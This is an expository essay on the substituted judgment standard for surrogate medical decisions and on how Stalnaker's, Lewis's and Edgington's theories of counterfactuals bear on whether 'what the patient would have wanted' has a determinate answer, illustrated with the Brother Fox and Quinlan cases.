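# What a Person Would Want If Competent: Counterfactual Idealisation of Preferences and Its Indeterminacy

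## What it means to decide as an incompetent person would have decided

Doctors often treat patients who cannot make decisions about their own care. Phillips and Wendler (2014), in *Clarifying substituted judgement*, cite a finding that 47 per cent of adults over 65 needed someone else to decide for them within 48 hours of entering hospital. Suppose a woman of seventy has a severe stroke and lies unconscious on a ventilator. Her doctors expect that with continued support she will live but never speak again or recognise her family. She left no written instructions and never talked about such a situation, and her daughter now has to say whether the ventilator should stay on. The doctors ask the daughter what her mother would want.

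The rule behind the doctors' question is the *substituted judgment standard*. In its usual form, it requires the person deciding for an incompetent patient to make the decision the patient would make now if competent. To apply the rule, the daughter needs a claim such as "if my mother were competent, she would refuse the ventilator". This claim is a *counterfactual*, a conditional about what would be true if things were different from how they actually are.

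English courts devised the substituted judgment rule in the early nineteenth century to manage the property of so-called lunatics. The law let the courts spend a lunatic's property only for that person's own benefit, which ruled out gifts to needy relatives even where the owner would clearly have wanted to make them. By asking what the owner would have done if of sound mind, the courts could approve the gifts. Broström (2007), in *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, reports that they wavered between asking what any reasonable lunatic would have done and asking what this particular lunatic would have done if reasonable. American courts later applied the rule to medical treatment, and medical ethicists now generally interpret it in the second way.

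### Competence and surrogates

*Competence* is the ability to understand, weigh and make a given decision. Some writers call it "capacity", and *Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland 2008, revised 2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the two terms as interchangeable in medicine. It lists four abilities on which most theorists agree: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant facts, appreciating that the facts apply to oneself, and reasoning from them to a decision. A patient can have some of these without the others. For example, an elderly woman with gangrene may repeat correctly that her surgeons want to amputate her feet to save her life, yet talk about what she will do once her feet have healed, because she does not believe that the facts apply to her.

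All of these abilities come in degrees. Doctors and courts still need a yes or no answer, because somebody must have the final say over the treatment, so they set a threshold for each decision. A patient may be competent to make a simple choice but not a complicated one, and may be competent in the morning but not after taking a drug that makes her drowsy. Some ethicists would also raise the threshold when the stakes are higher, so that a patient could be competent to accept a safe, life-saving treatment but not to refuse it. Their critics reply that a person's abilities do not change with the risks. Complete incapacity is rare. *Foregoing Life-Sustaining Treatments* (US President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine, 1983) names infants and unconscious patients as the main cases.

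A person can be competent without having good sense. Clinicians must not infer incompetence from an unusual choice, and a dialysis patient who prefers death to more dialysis can be fully competent. The imagined competent patient may therefore choose something that most people would reject. Competence also has degrees, so "if she were competent" covers both a woman who barely passes the threshold and the same woman at her most competent.

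A *surrogate*, or proxy, is whoever is responsible for deciding on the patient's behalf. Broström uses the word broadly to include a spouse, parent, adult child, sibling, friend, legal guardian or even a health professional. Most people never appoint a surrogate, so in the United States, according to Pope (2012), the most common surrogates are relatives and others whom doctors identify by following a statutory priority list. The nearest relative is not always the person who knows the patient best. A lawyer told the President's Commission about a man who had lived with a drinking companion for twenty years and whose only family was a daughter who had not seen him in that time.

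### Substituted judgment and its rivals

A surrogate can use two other standards instead of substituted judgment. The first is to follow a decision the patient made while still competent, typically in an *advance directive* such as a living will. The second is the *best interests standard*, under which the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient, whatever the patient would have chosen. The President's Commission counted the relief of suffering, the preservation or recovery of functioning, and the quality and length of life as parts of a patient's best interests.

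A patient's past instructions, what he would decide now, and his best interests can conflict. Suppose a man signs a living will at sixty, refusing any ventilator. At seventy he has grandchildren and tells his friends that he would put up with a great deal to see them grow up, but he never revises the document. Then an illness leaves him unconscious, and his doctors propose several painful weeks on a ventilator with a small chance of recovery. A surrogate who follows his instructions will decline, while one who asks what he would decide now will probably accept. His best interests depend on whether the small chance of recovery is worth those weeks of pain, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

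Ethicists disagree about whether a patient's earlier instructions should override substituted judgment or only serve as evidence for it. Jaworska, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, describes the orthodox ranking, in which the surrogate first honours any advance directive, as an aid to substituted judgment. Without one, the surrogate reconstructs the patient's decision from past choices and values, and turns to best interests only when that is impossible. The President's Commission also recommended using substituted judgment where possible and best interests otherwise.

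Broström distinguishes between using such a standard as a measure, a condition that a decision must meet to be right, and using it as a tool, an instruction for surrogates to follow when deciding. A poor measure may still be a useful tool. "Choose what you would choose for yourself" is a bad account of what makes a surrogate's decision right, but surrogates who followed it might often choose what the patient would have chosen. The truth of the counterfactual matters most when substituted judgment serves as a measure, because if there is no fact about what the patient would have decided, no decision can meet the standard.

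Defenders of substituted judgment usually favour it because they think it extends the patient's self-determination. They argue that doctors must respect a competent patient's informed refusal, even when they think it unwise, because the decision is hers, and that she keeps her claim to run her own life when she falls unconscious. An advance directive would honour that claim most directly, but few people write one, and no document can cover every illness and treatment. Without one that applies, they want the surrogate to make the decision she would have made, so that her care still follows her own values. They leave her best interests until last because judging them brings in other people's views of what is good for her. The link to autonomy is so widely accepted that even John Hardwig, who argues that guidelines for surrogates should also reflect the interests of those close to the patient,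 calls autonomy "the main reason we embrace substituted judgment", in a passage that Broström quotes. Broström himself doubts that people can determine anything through choices they never made.

The President's Commission made the argument more cautiously. It held that substituted judgment preserves self-determination only "to a certain extent", since the patient makes no valid choice at the time, so it gave surrogates less latitude than patients have. A competent adult may refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, but a surrogate who refuses one on her behalf needs more direct evidence of her values than a general dislike of transfusions.

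The argument from self-determination applies to people who were once competent, because a surrogate can reason from their values and past choices. Infants, young children and people with a profound intellectual disability from birth have no such record, so on the orthodox view a surrogate should decide by their best interests alone. Jaworska adds that these interests can still be quite personal. A child who cannot follow the medical options may care deeply about dancing, and a surrogate should give that weight. But this does not reconstruct an autonomous choice, because the child has never been able to make one.

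It is less clear why the standard fails for people who were never competent. Broström notes that some writers attribute the failure to a total absence of evidence. On that view, there is a fact about what such a person would have chosen, but nobody can discover it. Alternatively, there may be no such fact.

### Four ways to lack an answer

A surrogate who asks "what would she choose?" can come away without a usable answer for four different reasons.

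The answer may exist but be *unknown*. Suppose that the woman on the ventilator had watched her sister live through a stroke, had firmly decided to refuse long-term ventilation, and had told only a friend who has since died. The doctors' question has an answer, since she would refuse if competent, but her daughter has no way of finding this out. She could have learned it from a diary or a second friend who knew of the decision.

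The question may instead be *underspecified*, with different answers depending on how one fills it in. Phillips and Wendler describe a patient who avoided needles while competent and now needs intravenous antibiotics. Suppose he avoided needles out of fear. He would decline the antibiotics if the surrogate imagines him competent and as frightened as ever, but he may well accept them if the surrogate imagines him competent and calm. Even complete knowledge of the patient would not settle which version to consult, because both are competent. The missing details are the imagined person's beliefs, values, mood and outward circumstances at the moment of choice, which Broström calls *decision conditions*. Somebody has to select these conditions and justify the selection.

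Even after the surrogate has fixed the conditions, the answer may be *indeterminate*, meaning neither determinately true nor determinately false. Suppose a woman needs either surgery or radiotherapy, with equal prospects, and her surrogate has settled how informed, calm and clear-headed to imagine her. Her reasons for the two treatments are so closely balanced that she chooses surgery in some versions of the imagined scene and radiotherapy in others, and no fact about her, known or unknown, makes any version more faithful to who she was. *Proxy Consent and Counterfactuals* (Nagasawa 2008) raises this possibility for a man who had never been competent. Two imagined situations might resemble the actual one equally closely, and he might consent to stopping treatment in only one of them.

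Finally, the claim and its opposite may both be *false*. Imagine a man who tossed a coin whenever two treatments struck him as equally good. It is false that he would choose surgery if competent, and also false that he would choose radiotherapy, because he would toss the coin and it could land either way. The philosopher David Lewis held that a counterfactual is true only if its consequence holds in every one of the closest alternatives to the actual situation. The man chooses surgery in some of these alternatives and radiotherapy in others, so both claims are false. Nagasawa points out in a footnote that on Lewis's theory the claim about the never-competent man is false rather than indeterminate. Whether such claims are indeterminate or false may therefore depend on the theory of conditionals one accepts, rather than on any difference in the facts about the patient.

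If it is false both that a patient would, if competent, consent to stopping treatment and that she would want it to continue, her hypothetical choice supports neither option over the other. In that case, a judge who rejects the first claim would be wrong to infer the second.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish these failures. In *What the patient would have decided*, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2006) call the usual formulation of the standard "indeterminate in content" and conclude that it offers surrogates little or no guidance. They object that this formulation leaves out the decision conditions, which is a problem of underspecification.

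Most published objections are that nobody knows what the patient would have decided, even though there is an answer. Broström makes this observation about the literature up to 2007, and *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* repeats it. Critics point out that few patients faced anything like their present situation while competent, and that relatives may mistake their own preferences for the patient's. Objections to the counterfactual reasoning itself are rarer, though *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* (Johansson and Broström, 2009) discusses several attempts to repair it.

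More recent criticism also questions how much weight the answer should carry. *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) introduces a debate about an article by the ethicist Brudney, who compares a devout, long-standing Jehovah's Witness with a recent and lukewarm convert. Both would refuse a blood transfusion, but Brudney thinks the devout patient's refusal should count for much more. He doubts the authority of the answer, but both of his examples do have an answer. How often the question is underspecified or indeterminate, or both possible answers are false, is a separate matter that no diary or testimony can settle.

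## How possible-world semantics makes a counterfactual true, false or indeterminate

The daughter of the woman on the ventilator needs to know whether "if my mother were competent, she would refuse" is true. She can learn about her mother's actual life by reading her letters and questioning her mother's friends, but the claim is about what her mother would do in a situation that isn't actual. Philosophers have proposed several rules for when such a claim is true. The rules mostly give the same answer for people with firm views, but different answers for people who could have decided either way.

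One simple rule counts "if A, then C" as true whenever A is false or C is true. This rule is useless here because the mother is not competent, so "if she were competent, she would refuse" and "if she were competent, she would accept" would both be true. A stricter rule counts the conditional as true only if C holds in every possible situation where A holds. Hardly any claim about a patient could pass that test, because the situations in which the mother is competent include some where she grew up in another religion or believes that her doctors misread the scan.

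The strict rule also conflicts with the fact that adding a condition can reverse a counterfactual. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true even though the match would not have lit if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. Similarly, the daughter can believe that her mother would refuse the ventilator if competent, and also that she would accept it if she were competent and expected a full recovery. Some philosophers still defend the strict rule by letting the conversation determine which possibilities count, so that mentioning the room without oxygen makes it count. They then have to explain which possibilities are added, and several appeal to similarity, as the rival theories do.

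The match also illustrates a problem that Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. Anyone who imagines striking it keeps some facts fixed, such as the presence of oxygen and the dryness of the match head, and gives up others, such as the fact that the match never lit. The problem is how to specify which facts to keep without relying on another counterfactual. A rule that keeps the facts that would still hold if the match were struck is circular, because it relies on one.

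### Stalnaker's rule

In *A Theory of Conditionals*, Stalnaker (1968) started from how people decide whether to believe a conditional. They add the antecedent to their beliefs, change their other beliefs only as far as consistency requires, and then consider whether the consequent is true. To explain when a conditional is true, rather than when to believe it, he replaced the adjusted beliefs with a *possible world*, a complete way things could be.

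His theory uses a *selection function*, *f*. Given an antecedent A and a starting world *w*, the function selects a single world, *f*(A, *w*), in which A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from *w*. "If A, would C" is true at *w* if C is true in the selected world, and false if C is false there. If A is already true at *w*, the function selects *w* itself. The selections must also fit a single ordering of worlds by their resemblance to *w*, so one world cannot count as more similar to *w* than another for one antecedent and less similar for a different one.

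Either C or its negation is true in the selected world, so one of "if A, would C" and "if A, would not C" is always true. Stalnaker thought this explained how people contradict each other's counterfactuals. Someone who rejects the claim that America would have stayed out of Vietnam if Kennedy had lived usually replies that if he had lived, America would still have gone in.

The theory also explains how evidence from the actual world can bear on a situation that never arose. Stalnaker imagines wondering what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. The selected world has the same history up to yesterday and the same boss with the same habits, so Stalnaker can learn something about it by asking the boss's secretary what mood the boss was in. A surrogate can likewise use what the mother said to her friends as evidence about the imagined mother, because the actual and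 imagined mothers share a past.

### Lewis's rule

David Lewis thought that there was often no single nearest world. He ordered worlds by their closeness to the actual one and allowed ties. On his rule, "if A, would C" is true in either of two cases:

- there is no possible world in which A holds; or
- some world in which A and C both hold is closer than every world in which A holds and C does not.

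When there are nearest worlds in which A holds, the second condition means that C holds in all of them.

Lewis used the longer wording because he rejected the *limit assumption*, the principle that whenever A is possible, at least one world where A holds is nearest. His example was a printed line one inch long, which we suppose to be longer. For any world where the line exceeds an inch, there is a closer one where it exceeds an inch by less, so no world is nearest. Stalnaker replied that in most contexts such tiny differences do not count. Other defenders of the assumption have a stronger argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*. On Lewis's view, if the line were longer than an inch, it would be under 1½ inches, under 1⅓ inches, under 1¼ inches, and so on. Together, these claims seem to entail that if the line were longer than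 an inch, it would be no longer than an inch. A surrogate would face a similar problem only by treating every minute gain in a patient's understanding as a further departure from reality, but nobody measures competence so finely. The examples below assume that there are nearest worlds.

The first condition in Lewis's rule makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent *vacuously true*, whatever its consequent. For example, Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. On Lewis's rule, it is true that if he had succeeded he would have ended world hunger, and also true that he would not have. Stalnaker reached the same result by having the function select an "absurd world", in which every statement is true, when the antecedent is impossible. If a patient could not possibly have been competent, as someone might suspect of certain people who never were, then "he would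 consent" and "he would refuse" would both be vacuously true, and a surrogate could cite either.

Many philosophers find this result hard to accept, since the claim about Hobbes and world hunger sounds false. Some add impossible worlds to the theory and apply the usual rule to those, but they must then explain what makes one impossible world closer than another. Defenders of the standard view, such as Timothy Williamson, reply that the claim sounds false only because people judge counterfactuals by a rule of thumb that is generally reliable but fails when the antecedent is impossible.

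### Which worlds are near

Both rules depend on an ordering of worlds, so a surrogate who applies them must know what makes one world nearer than another. In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, Lewis relied on ordinary judgments of overall similarity. He compared them to the judgment that Seattle resembles San Francisco more closely than it resembles Los Angeles, which depends on how much weight one gives to climate, architecture and so on. He accepted that this made his theory vague, because he thought counterfactuals were equally vague.

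Kit Fine objected in 1975 that overall similarity gives the wrong answers. Suppose President Nixon had a button that would launch nuclear missiles, and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit prevents the launch is much more like the actual world than a world destroyed by nuclear war. The short-circuit world is therefore nearer by overall similarity, which makes the claim false.

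In 1979 Lewis responded by ranking the kinds of similarity that matter, in descending order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Maximise the region of space and time in which particular facts match those of the actual world exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

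Suppose that a small violation of law gets Nixon's finger onto the button. The short-circuit world requires another small violation to stop the launch, and even then it matches the actual world only approximately, because pressing the button leaves traces such as a fingerprint and a memory. Removing every trace would require a vast number of further violations, which rank as the worst departure of all. The world with the war is therefore nearer, as it should be.

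In the resulting picture, which Edgington (2008) describes in *Counterfactuals*, the relevant worlds are exactly like the actual world until shortly before the time of the antecedent. They then diverge from it inconspicuously and obey the actual laws afterwards. This helps surrogates because it preserves almost all of a patient's past, including her upbringing, her marriage and her religion. However, it does not guarantee that she is still ill in the nearest world where she is competent.

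Even so, the ranking sometimes gives the wrong result. Edgington describes a traveller whose car breaks down on the way to the airport, and who tells the mechanic that if he had caught his plane, he would be halfway to Paris by now. The mechanic has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, and replies that the traveller would be dead. The mechanic seems to be right, even if the crash was a rare chance event that nobody could have predicted. But the ranking gives no weight to keeping the crash, because it happened after the traveller would have boarded. Edgington proposes to hold fixed any later facts that bear on the outcome and do not causally depend on the antecedent.

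Philosophers disagree about a similar case, in which a man declines to bet on a coin toss and the coin lands heads. Many people would tell him that if he had bet on heads he would have won, since his bet could not have affected the coin. Ian Phillips argues that if the coin's behaviour was really undetermined, nothing guarantees that it would still have landed heads. Rieger (2017), in *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*, doubts that anyone can settle the disagreement, because people evaluate the claim in both ways and neither seems to be a mistake. He also points out that Lewis chose his ranking to fit the counterfactuals people already accept. The ranking therefore has little independent authority when people disagree, and a surrogate could not use it to show that a relative had imagined the patient wrongly.

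Lewis offered the ranking only as a default, since the context can change which similarities matter. The philosopher W. V. Quine considered what Julius Caesar would have done if he had commanded in the Korean War. We would naturally say that he would have used the atom bomb if we were discussing his ruthlessness, but catapults if we were discussing his knowledge of weapons. Stalnaker compared this to the way "everyone" refers to different groups on different occasions. The word "if" keeps the same meaning, but the context supplies the selection function, so the same sentence can be true in one conversation and false in another.

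The man who avoided needles out of fear is an example. He keeps his fear under one selection function and loses it under another, so the surrogate's question is underspecified until someone says which function is being used.

### A tie between two worlds

A tie can remain even after everyone has agreed what to hold fixed. Suppose that a man of eighty lies unconscious after an accident and his doctors propose a feeding tube. Let A be "he is competent and the doctors ask him about the tube", and let C be "he says yes". He always gives a plain answer, so if he does not say yes he says no. Besides the actual world, consider three others:

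- In world *u*, he is competent, thinks first of his granddaughter's wedding, and says yes.
- In world *v*, he is competent, thinks first of his late wife's months on a feeding tube, and says no.
- In world *z*, he is competent and says yes, but his wife never had a feeding tube.

World *z* changes years of his history, so it is farther from the actual world than the others. Worlds *u* and *v* have the same past and differ only in which thought comes to him first. Nothing about the actual man makes either thought more faithful to him, so *u* and *v* are equally near.

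On Lewis's rule, "he would say yes" is true only if he says yes in both *u* and *v*. He says no in *v*, so the claim is false. "He would say no" is also false, because he says yes in *u*.

Stalnaker's rule requires the function to select one world, but nothing favours *u* or *v*. Stalnaker's later solution was *supervaluation*, which logicians also use for vague words. It counts a sentence as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and indeterminate otherwise. For example, some acceptable definitions of "tall" include a man of borderline height and others do not, so "he is tall" is indeterminate. "Either he is tall or he is not" is still true, because it is true on every definition. For the man who needs a feeding tube, there are two acceptable selection functions, one selecting *u* and the other *v*. They give different answers,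 so the counterfactual is indeterminate.

| If he were competent and the doctors asked him | Lewis's rule | *u* selected | *v* selected | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "he would say yes" | false | true | false | indeterminate |
| "he would say no" | false | false | true | indeterminate |
| "he would say yes", or else "he would say no" | false | true | true | true |
| "he would say yes or no" | true | true | true | true |

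The bottom two rows sound alike. The last is a single conditional with "yes or no" inside it, and it is true because he gives one answer or the other in every nearby world. The row above it joins two conditionals with "or". On Lewis's rule, it is true only if one of those conditionals is true. Under supervaluation, it is true even though neither conditional is. Rieger calls this keeping the principle in letter but not in spirit.

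A judge might argue that it is not true that the man would say yes, so he would say no. On Lewis's rule, this conclusion does not follow. On Stalnaker's, it does, but the premise is indeterminate, so the judge is not entitled to assert it.

A small change in the facts can break the tie. If the man had said every week for a year that he wanted above all to be at the wedding, *u* would probably be nearer than *v*, and on both theories he would say yes.

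### Conditional excluded middle

The third row of the table is an instance of *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that for any A and C, either "if A, would C" is true or "if A, would not C" is true. Stalnaker accepted the principle and Lewis rejected it.

The standard counterexample, from Quine, concerns the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. Neither "if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" nor "if they had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French" seems true. But if they had been compatriots and Bizet had not been Italian, both would presumably have been French, so the principle seems to require one of the two claims to be true. Lewis took this as a reason to give up the principle. Stalnaker replied that it is vague whether the situation in which both are Italian or the one in which both are French is closer to the actual one. Each way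 of making the comparison precise makes one of the claims true, so "one or the other" is true although neither claim is determinately true. Rieger notes that the example may not be quite symmetrical, because Verdi's birthplace near Parma belonged to the French Empire when he was born in 1813. The example of a coin that nobody tosses avoids this difficulty.

Lewis also relied on *duality*, the principle that "if A, might C" means the same as "it is not the case that if A, would not C". Duality fits the man in the example, who might say yes and might say no. But combined with conditional excluded middle, it has the absurd consequence that he would do whatever he might do. Suppose that he might say yes. Duality then implies that it is not the case that he would not say yes, and conditional excluded middle implies that he would.

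Stalnaker avoided this by rejecting duality. He suggested that "might" usually applies to the whole conditional and expresses what the speaker cannot rule out. "If they had invited John, he might have come" then means roughly "for all I know, if they had invited John, he would have come". So a daughter who says her mother might have accepted the ventilator is admitting that she doesn't know whether her mother would have, whereas Lewis would take her to be making a claim about her mother, which is true only if her mother accepts in some of the nearest worlds.

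The way people speak gives conditional excluded middle some support. If you tell a friend that it is not the case that he would live if he ate a certain mushroom, he will conclude that he would die. "No one would decline if we invited them" also seems equivalent to "everyone would not decline if we invited them", as it would be if the principle held. Santorio (2025), in *Conditional Excluded Middle in Informational Semantics*, changes the standard account of logical consequence so that one can keep both the principle and the clash between "would not" and "might", instead of choosing between them. He confines his theory to "if" sentences about what is actually the case, but thinks it could in principle extend to counterfactuals.

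Some philosophers have used conditional excluded middle to argue that there is always a fact about what a person would freely have chosen. Pruss (2002), in *The Subjunctive Conditional Law of Excluded Middle*, explains the argument with the example of a man who is never offered a bribe. If Stalnaker's use of supervaluation is right, the argument fails, because "he would take it or he would not" can be true even if neither half is true.

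### How likely is it that she would have refused?

The strongest argument for conditional excluded middle comes from probability. When a fair coin is never flipped, most people say it is 50 per cent likely that it would have landed heads if someone had flipped it, and 50 per cent likely that it would have landed tails. The two conditionals cannot both be true, so the probability that one of them is true is the sum, 100 per cent. But the coin lands heads in some of the nearest worlds where it is flipped and tails in others, so on Lewis's rule both conditionals are certainly false, and each should have a probability of zero.

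The coin example also casts doubt on duality. Someone can be 50 per cent confident that the coin would have landed heads and certain that it might have landed tails. If those claims contradicted each other, as duality implies, someone certain of the second should have no confidence in the first. Mandelkern (2018) argues from such judgments in *Talking About Worlds* that duality is false and conditional excluded middle is correct.

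A defender of Lewis can reply that the 50 per cent belongs inside the conditional. On this view, people really believe that if someone had flipped the coin, it would have had a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and that is true in all the nearest worlds. Edgington answers with a medical case. A doctor tells Fred that she is about 90 per cent sure that an operation will cure him. Fred declines it, and the doctor, who has learned nothing new, still thinks it about 90 per cent likely that he would have been cured. She need not believe that his chances are 90 per cent in every nearby world where he has the operation. She may think that it could have gone in ways that would have left him with very little chance, and her 90 per cent already takes those possibilities into account.

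Stalnaker's theory does not account for the doctor's confidence either. The operation fails in some nearby worlds, so the claim that it would have cured Fred is indeterminate. Edgington complains that the theory unhelpfully makes a vast number of counterfactuals indeterminate. She adds that attempts to explain how an almost certainly indeterminate claim could be 90 per cent likely have all run into difficulties.

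Jonathan Bennett considered another proposal, which relaxes Lewis's rule so that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in almost all of the nearest worlds. But any cut-off allows two counterfactuals to be true when the one that combines their consequents is not. Suppose the cut-off is 99 per cent and a bag holds a hundred numbered balls. Then it is true that if you had drawn a ball, it would not have been number 1, and also true that it would not have been number 2. Yet it is not true that it would have been neither, because that holds in only 98 per cent of the cases.

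Edgington concludes that counterfactuals do not have truth conditions. On her view, judging whether C would have happened if A had means supposing A and estimating how likely C was on that supposition. The surrogate assigns probabilities to the relevant worlds and adds up the probabilities of those where the patient refuses. In the feeding-tube case, if *u* and *v* are equally probable, the probability of refusal is 50 per cent. As Edgington acknowledges, this theory still needs an account of which worlds are relevant, so the problem of similarity remains. But it lets a surrogate say something more useful than "false" or "indeterminate" about a patient who would refuse in nine out of ten nearby worlds.

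A probability alone does not show whether the answer to a counterfactual question is unknown or indeterminate. Suppose a son says there is a 70 per cent chance his father would have refused. He may mean that his father had a settled view but the evidence about it is incomplete, in which case finding a lost letter could move the figure to 100 or zero. Or he may know his father thoroughly and mean that his father refuses in about 70 per cent of the nearest worlds, in which case no letter would settle the question.

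### How widespread is the indeterminacy?

Alan Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, even ones that seem obviously true, such as "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally." According to quantum mechanics, there is a minute chance that all the air in the office would tunnel through the walls. It therefore seems that the air might do this if I were there, and if it might, then it is false that I would breathe normally. The same argument applies to almost anything people say about what would have happened.

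Critics have objected to the argument in different ways. Karen Lewis argues that such remote possibilities are irrelevant in ordinary conversations. H. Orri Stefánsson denies that "might" contradicts "would". On his view, the chance of an airless room prevents us from knowing the claim but does not make it false. Alexander Kocurek thinks the argument shows at most that such claims are unsettled.

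A surrogate can safely ignore possibilities as remote as tunnelling air. Edgington puts more weight on cases where the chance of the opposite outcome is around 10 per cent, which is too large to dismiss. Claims about what people would do are often of this sort. Fred's friends might say with confidence, "If Fred had been in London, he would have got in touch", although in some nearby world he is tired and does not call. On Lewis's rule, one such world is enough to make the claim false. If a surrogate's decision were right only when the patient made the same decision in all the nearest worlds, few decisions would be right, even for patients whose families knew them very well.

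Rieger thinks the indeterminacy goes deeper than Lewis and Stalnaker allowed. Both admitted that many counterfactuals have no definite truth value, but believed that in a good proportion of cases every reasonable way of weighing similarities gives the same verdict. Rieger replies that philosophers cannot agree even on basic principles such as conditional excluded middle. He adds that some counterfactuals describe the speaker's evidence rather than the nearest worlds. Suppose the butler has committed a crime, and the cook and the gardener were the only other suspects. Holmes saw the gardener at work at the time, so he can later explain his suspicions by saying that if it had not been the butler, it would have been the cook. Watson, who saw the cook at work, can say the same of the gardener. Their claims differ only because they saw different suspects at work. Two sisters who make opposite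 claims about what their father would have chosen may likewise each be reporting what her own evidence suggested.

At the other extreme, some philosophers deny that there is any indeterminacy. John Hawthorne prefers the view that for every possibility there is a unique closest world in which it is realised. If he is right, the man who needs the feeding tube would have given one particular answer, and the apparent tie only reflects our ignorance of what it was. Jeremy Goodman has drawn out some strange consequences of taking conditional excluded middle this seriously. On this view, in a universe that contains only two exactly similar iron spheres, one particular sphere would have been the heavier if their masses had differed. Since the spheres are physically alike, this must be a non-physical fact about it. Rieger regards this as a reason to reject the view. He appeals to an old joke in which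 a boy on a first date learns that the girl does not like potato pancakes and has no sister, so he asks whether her sister would like potato pancakes if she had one. The joke depends on everyone's sense that his question has no answer.

Rieger thinks that counterfactuals depend on human interests in a way that disqualifies them from use in science, though he grants that they are useful in everyday reasoning and may matter in legal discussion. This dependence is less of a problem for surrogates, who are trying to respect a particular person and have reasons to give her lasting values more weight than a passing thought. When a lifelong Jehovah's Witness needs blood, any reasonable weighing of similarities will rank the worlds where she refuses it as the nearest, or at least as by far the most probable. The man who needs the feeding tube had lasting reasons on both sides, so giving priority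 to his values does not settle whether he would want it.

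## Imagining the person competent without imagining the illness away

A surrogate can get the wrong answer about what a patient would want, even when the patient's views are firm and well known. On the possible-world theories, the answer depends on her *nearest competent counterpart*, the person as she is in the nearest possible world where she is competent. If a stroke has left the actual woman unconscious, her counterpart may have had a mild stroke or none. The counterpart is awake and talking to her daughter, so she does not want to die. But her wish to go on living doesn't help the daughter decide what to do for the actual woman, who will never wake up.

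### Brother Fox and the respirator

The standard example is the American court case about Joseph Charles Fox, an 83-year-old member of a Catholic religious order who had a routine hernia operation on 2 October 1979. During surgery his heart and breathing failed. His heart started again, but lack of oxygen had severely damaged his brain, and his doctors concluded that he was in a permanent vegetative state. He could no longer breathe without a respirator. Philip Eichner, his friend and religious superior, consulted Fox's ten nieces and nephews, then asked the hospital to remove the respirator. The hospital refused, so Eichner went to court, and in December Judge Robert Meade ruled in his favour.

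Fox had not written a living will, but he had talked with Eichner and others about Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman who collapsed at a party in 1975 and never regained consciousness. Her father had gone to court in New Jersey to have her respirator removed. According to Nagasawa, Fox agreed with Pope Pius XII that withdrawing a respirator is morally justified only if the patient is "deeply unconscious" and "completely hopeless".

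Meade concluded that Fox, if competent, would direct the doctors to remove the respirator. In 1983 the philosopher Edward Wierenga objected that if Fox were competent he would be conscious, since nobody can consent while unconscious. Fox would then be neither deeply unconscious nor completely hopeless, so by his own principle removing the respirator would be wrong, and he would not ask anyone to do it. Wierenga accepted that Eichner's request was valid, but argued that the substituted judgment standard could not explain why, and proposed a principle based on the patient's best interests instead.

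The argument relies heavily on the word "only", which may be too strong. The New Jersey court's opinion, which appears in the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Case Study Matter of Quinlan* (2021), quotes the Pope's answer to a question about deeply unconscious patients, including completely hopeless ones. He said that in such cases the respirator is an extraordinary means of preserving life and that nobody has a duty to use it. He does not say in the quoted passage that conscious patients must accept one. A man who simply agreed with this answer would therefore have no principle against refusing a respirator while awake.

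Barnbaum (1996), in *Euthanasia and counterfactual consent*, reports a milder form of the objection, in which Fox's view just did not extend to conscious patients. This form needs the further premise that a conscious Fox would rather go on living. That is plausible, and Nagasawa thinks the same is true of many patients, who would want to keep their respirators if they were well enough to make and express decisions.

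Barnbaum removes the guesswork by inventing a patient, the Rational Man, who thinks his life is worth living exactly as long as he can reason. When he falls into a coma, it seems right to say that he would want to die. But in every world where he can consent, he can also reason, so he wants to live. The ordinary reading of the counterfactual therefore gives the wrong answer about him, however well his surrogate knows him.

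Meade's ruling probably did not depend on the counterfactual. McCormick and Veatch (1980), in *The Preservation of Life and Self-Determination*, point out that he rejected substituted judgment as a fiction. In his view, Fox had made the decision himself when he discussed Quinlan, and Eichner was only a "conduit" for it. Wierenga's objection does not affect that reasoning. But as McCormick and Veatch complain, a court that accepts only a patient's own earlier decision can do nothing for the many people who never made one. Their surrogates still need a way to ask what they would have wanted.

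### A miraculous lucid interval

The New Jersey court had already described a way to imagine a patient competent but still ill. In its 1976 opinion, it imagined Quinlan "miraculously lucid for an interval", aware that her condition was irreversible and about to return to it. The court had no doubt that she could then decide to have the respirator removed, even if she would die. It saw no logical difference between her choice and that of a competent patient dying painfully of cancer, whom nobody would keep on a respirator against his will.

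The court said that she "could" decide this, meaning that the law would respect her decision. It did not claim to know what she would decide. It thought her past remarks to friends were too weak as evidence, and left her guardian and family to judge. Nagasawa turns the passage into a test of what the patient would choose, under which a surrogate may consent to removing the respirator only if the patient would consent during such an interval. Meade also imagined Fox becoming competent "for a moment" to face his afflictions. Most clinical ethicists, according to Moore and colleagues, have at some point wondered what a patient would say "if we could talk to them right now".

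The picture suits some patients, such as those Barnbaum mentions with Alzheimer's disease. They can have short lucid periods as the illness progresses, so a relative who imagines one may be remembering a real one. But it would take a miracle for Fox to wake up, and Wierenga pointed out that Fox would know this. He might reason that another miracle could keep him awake, and beg the doctors to leave the respirator on. Fox's remarks about Quinlan are no evidence against this, because he was talking about patients who do not wake up. Barnbaum thinks that, on this reading, it is false that Fox would consent to turning the respirator off, whereas Nagasawa concludes only that nobody can determine whether he would.

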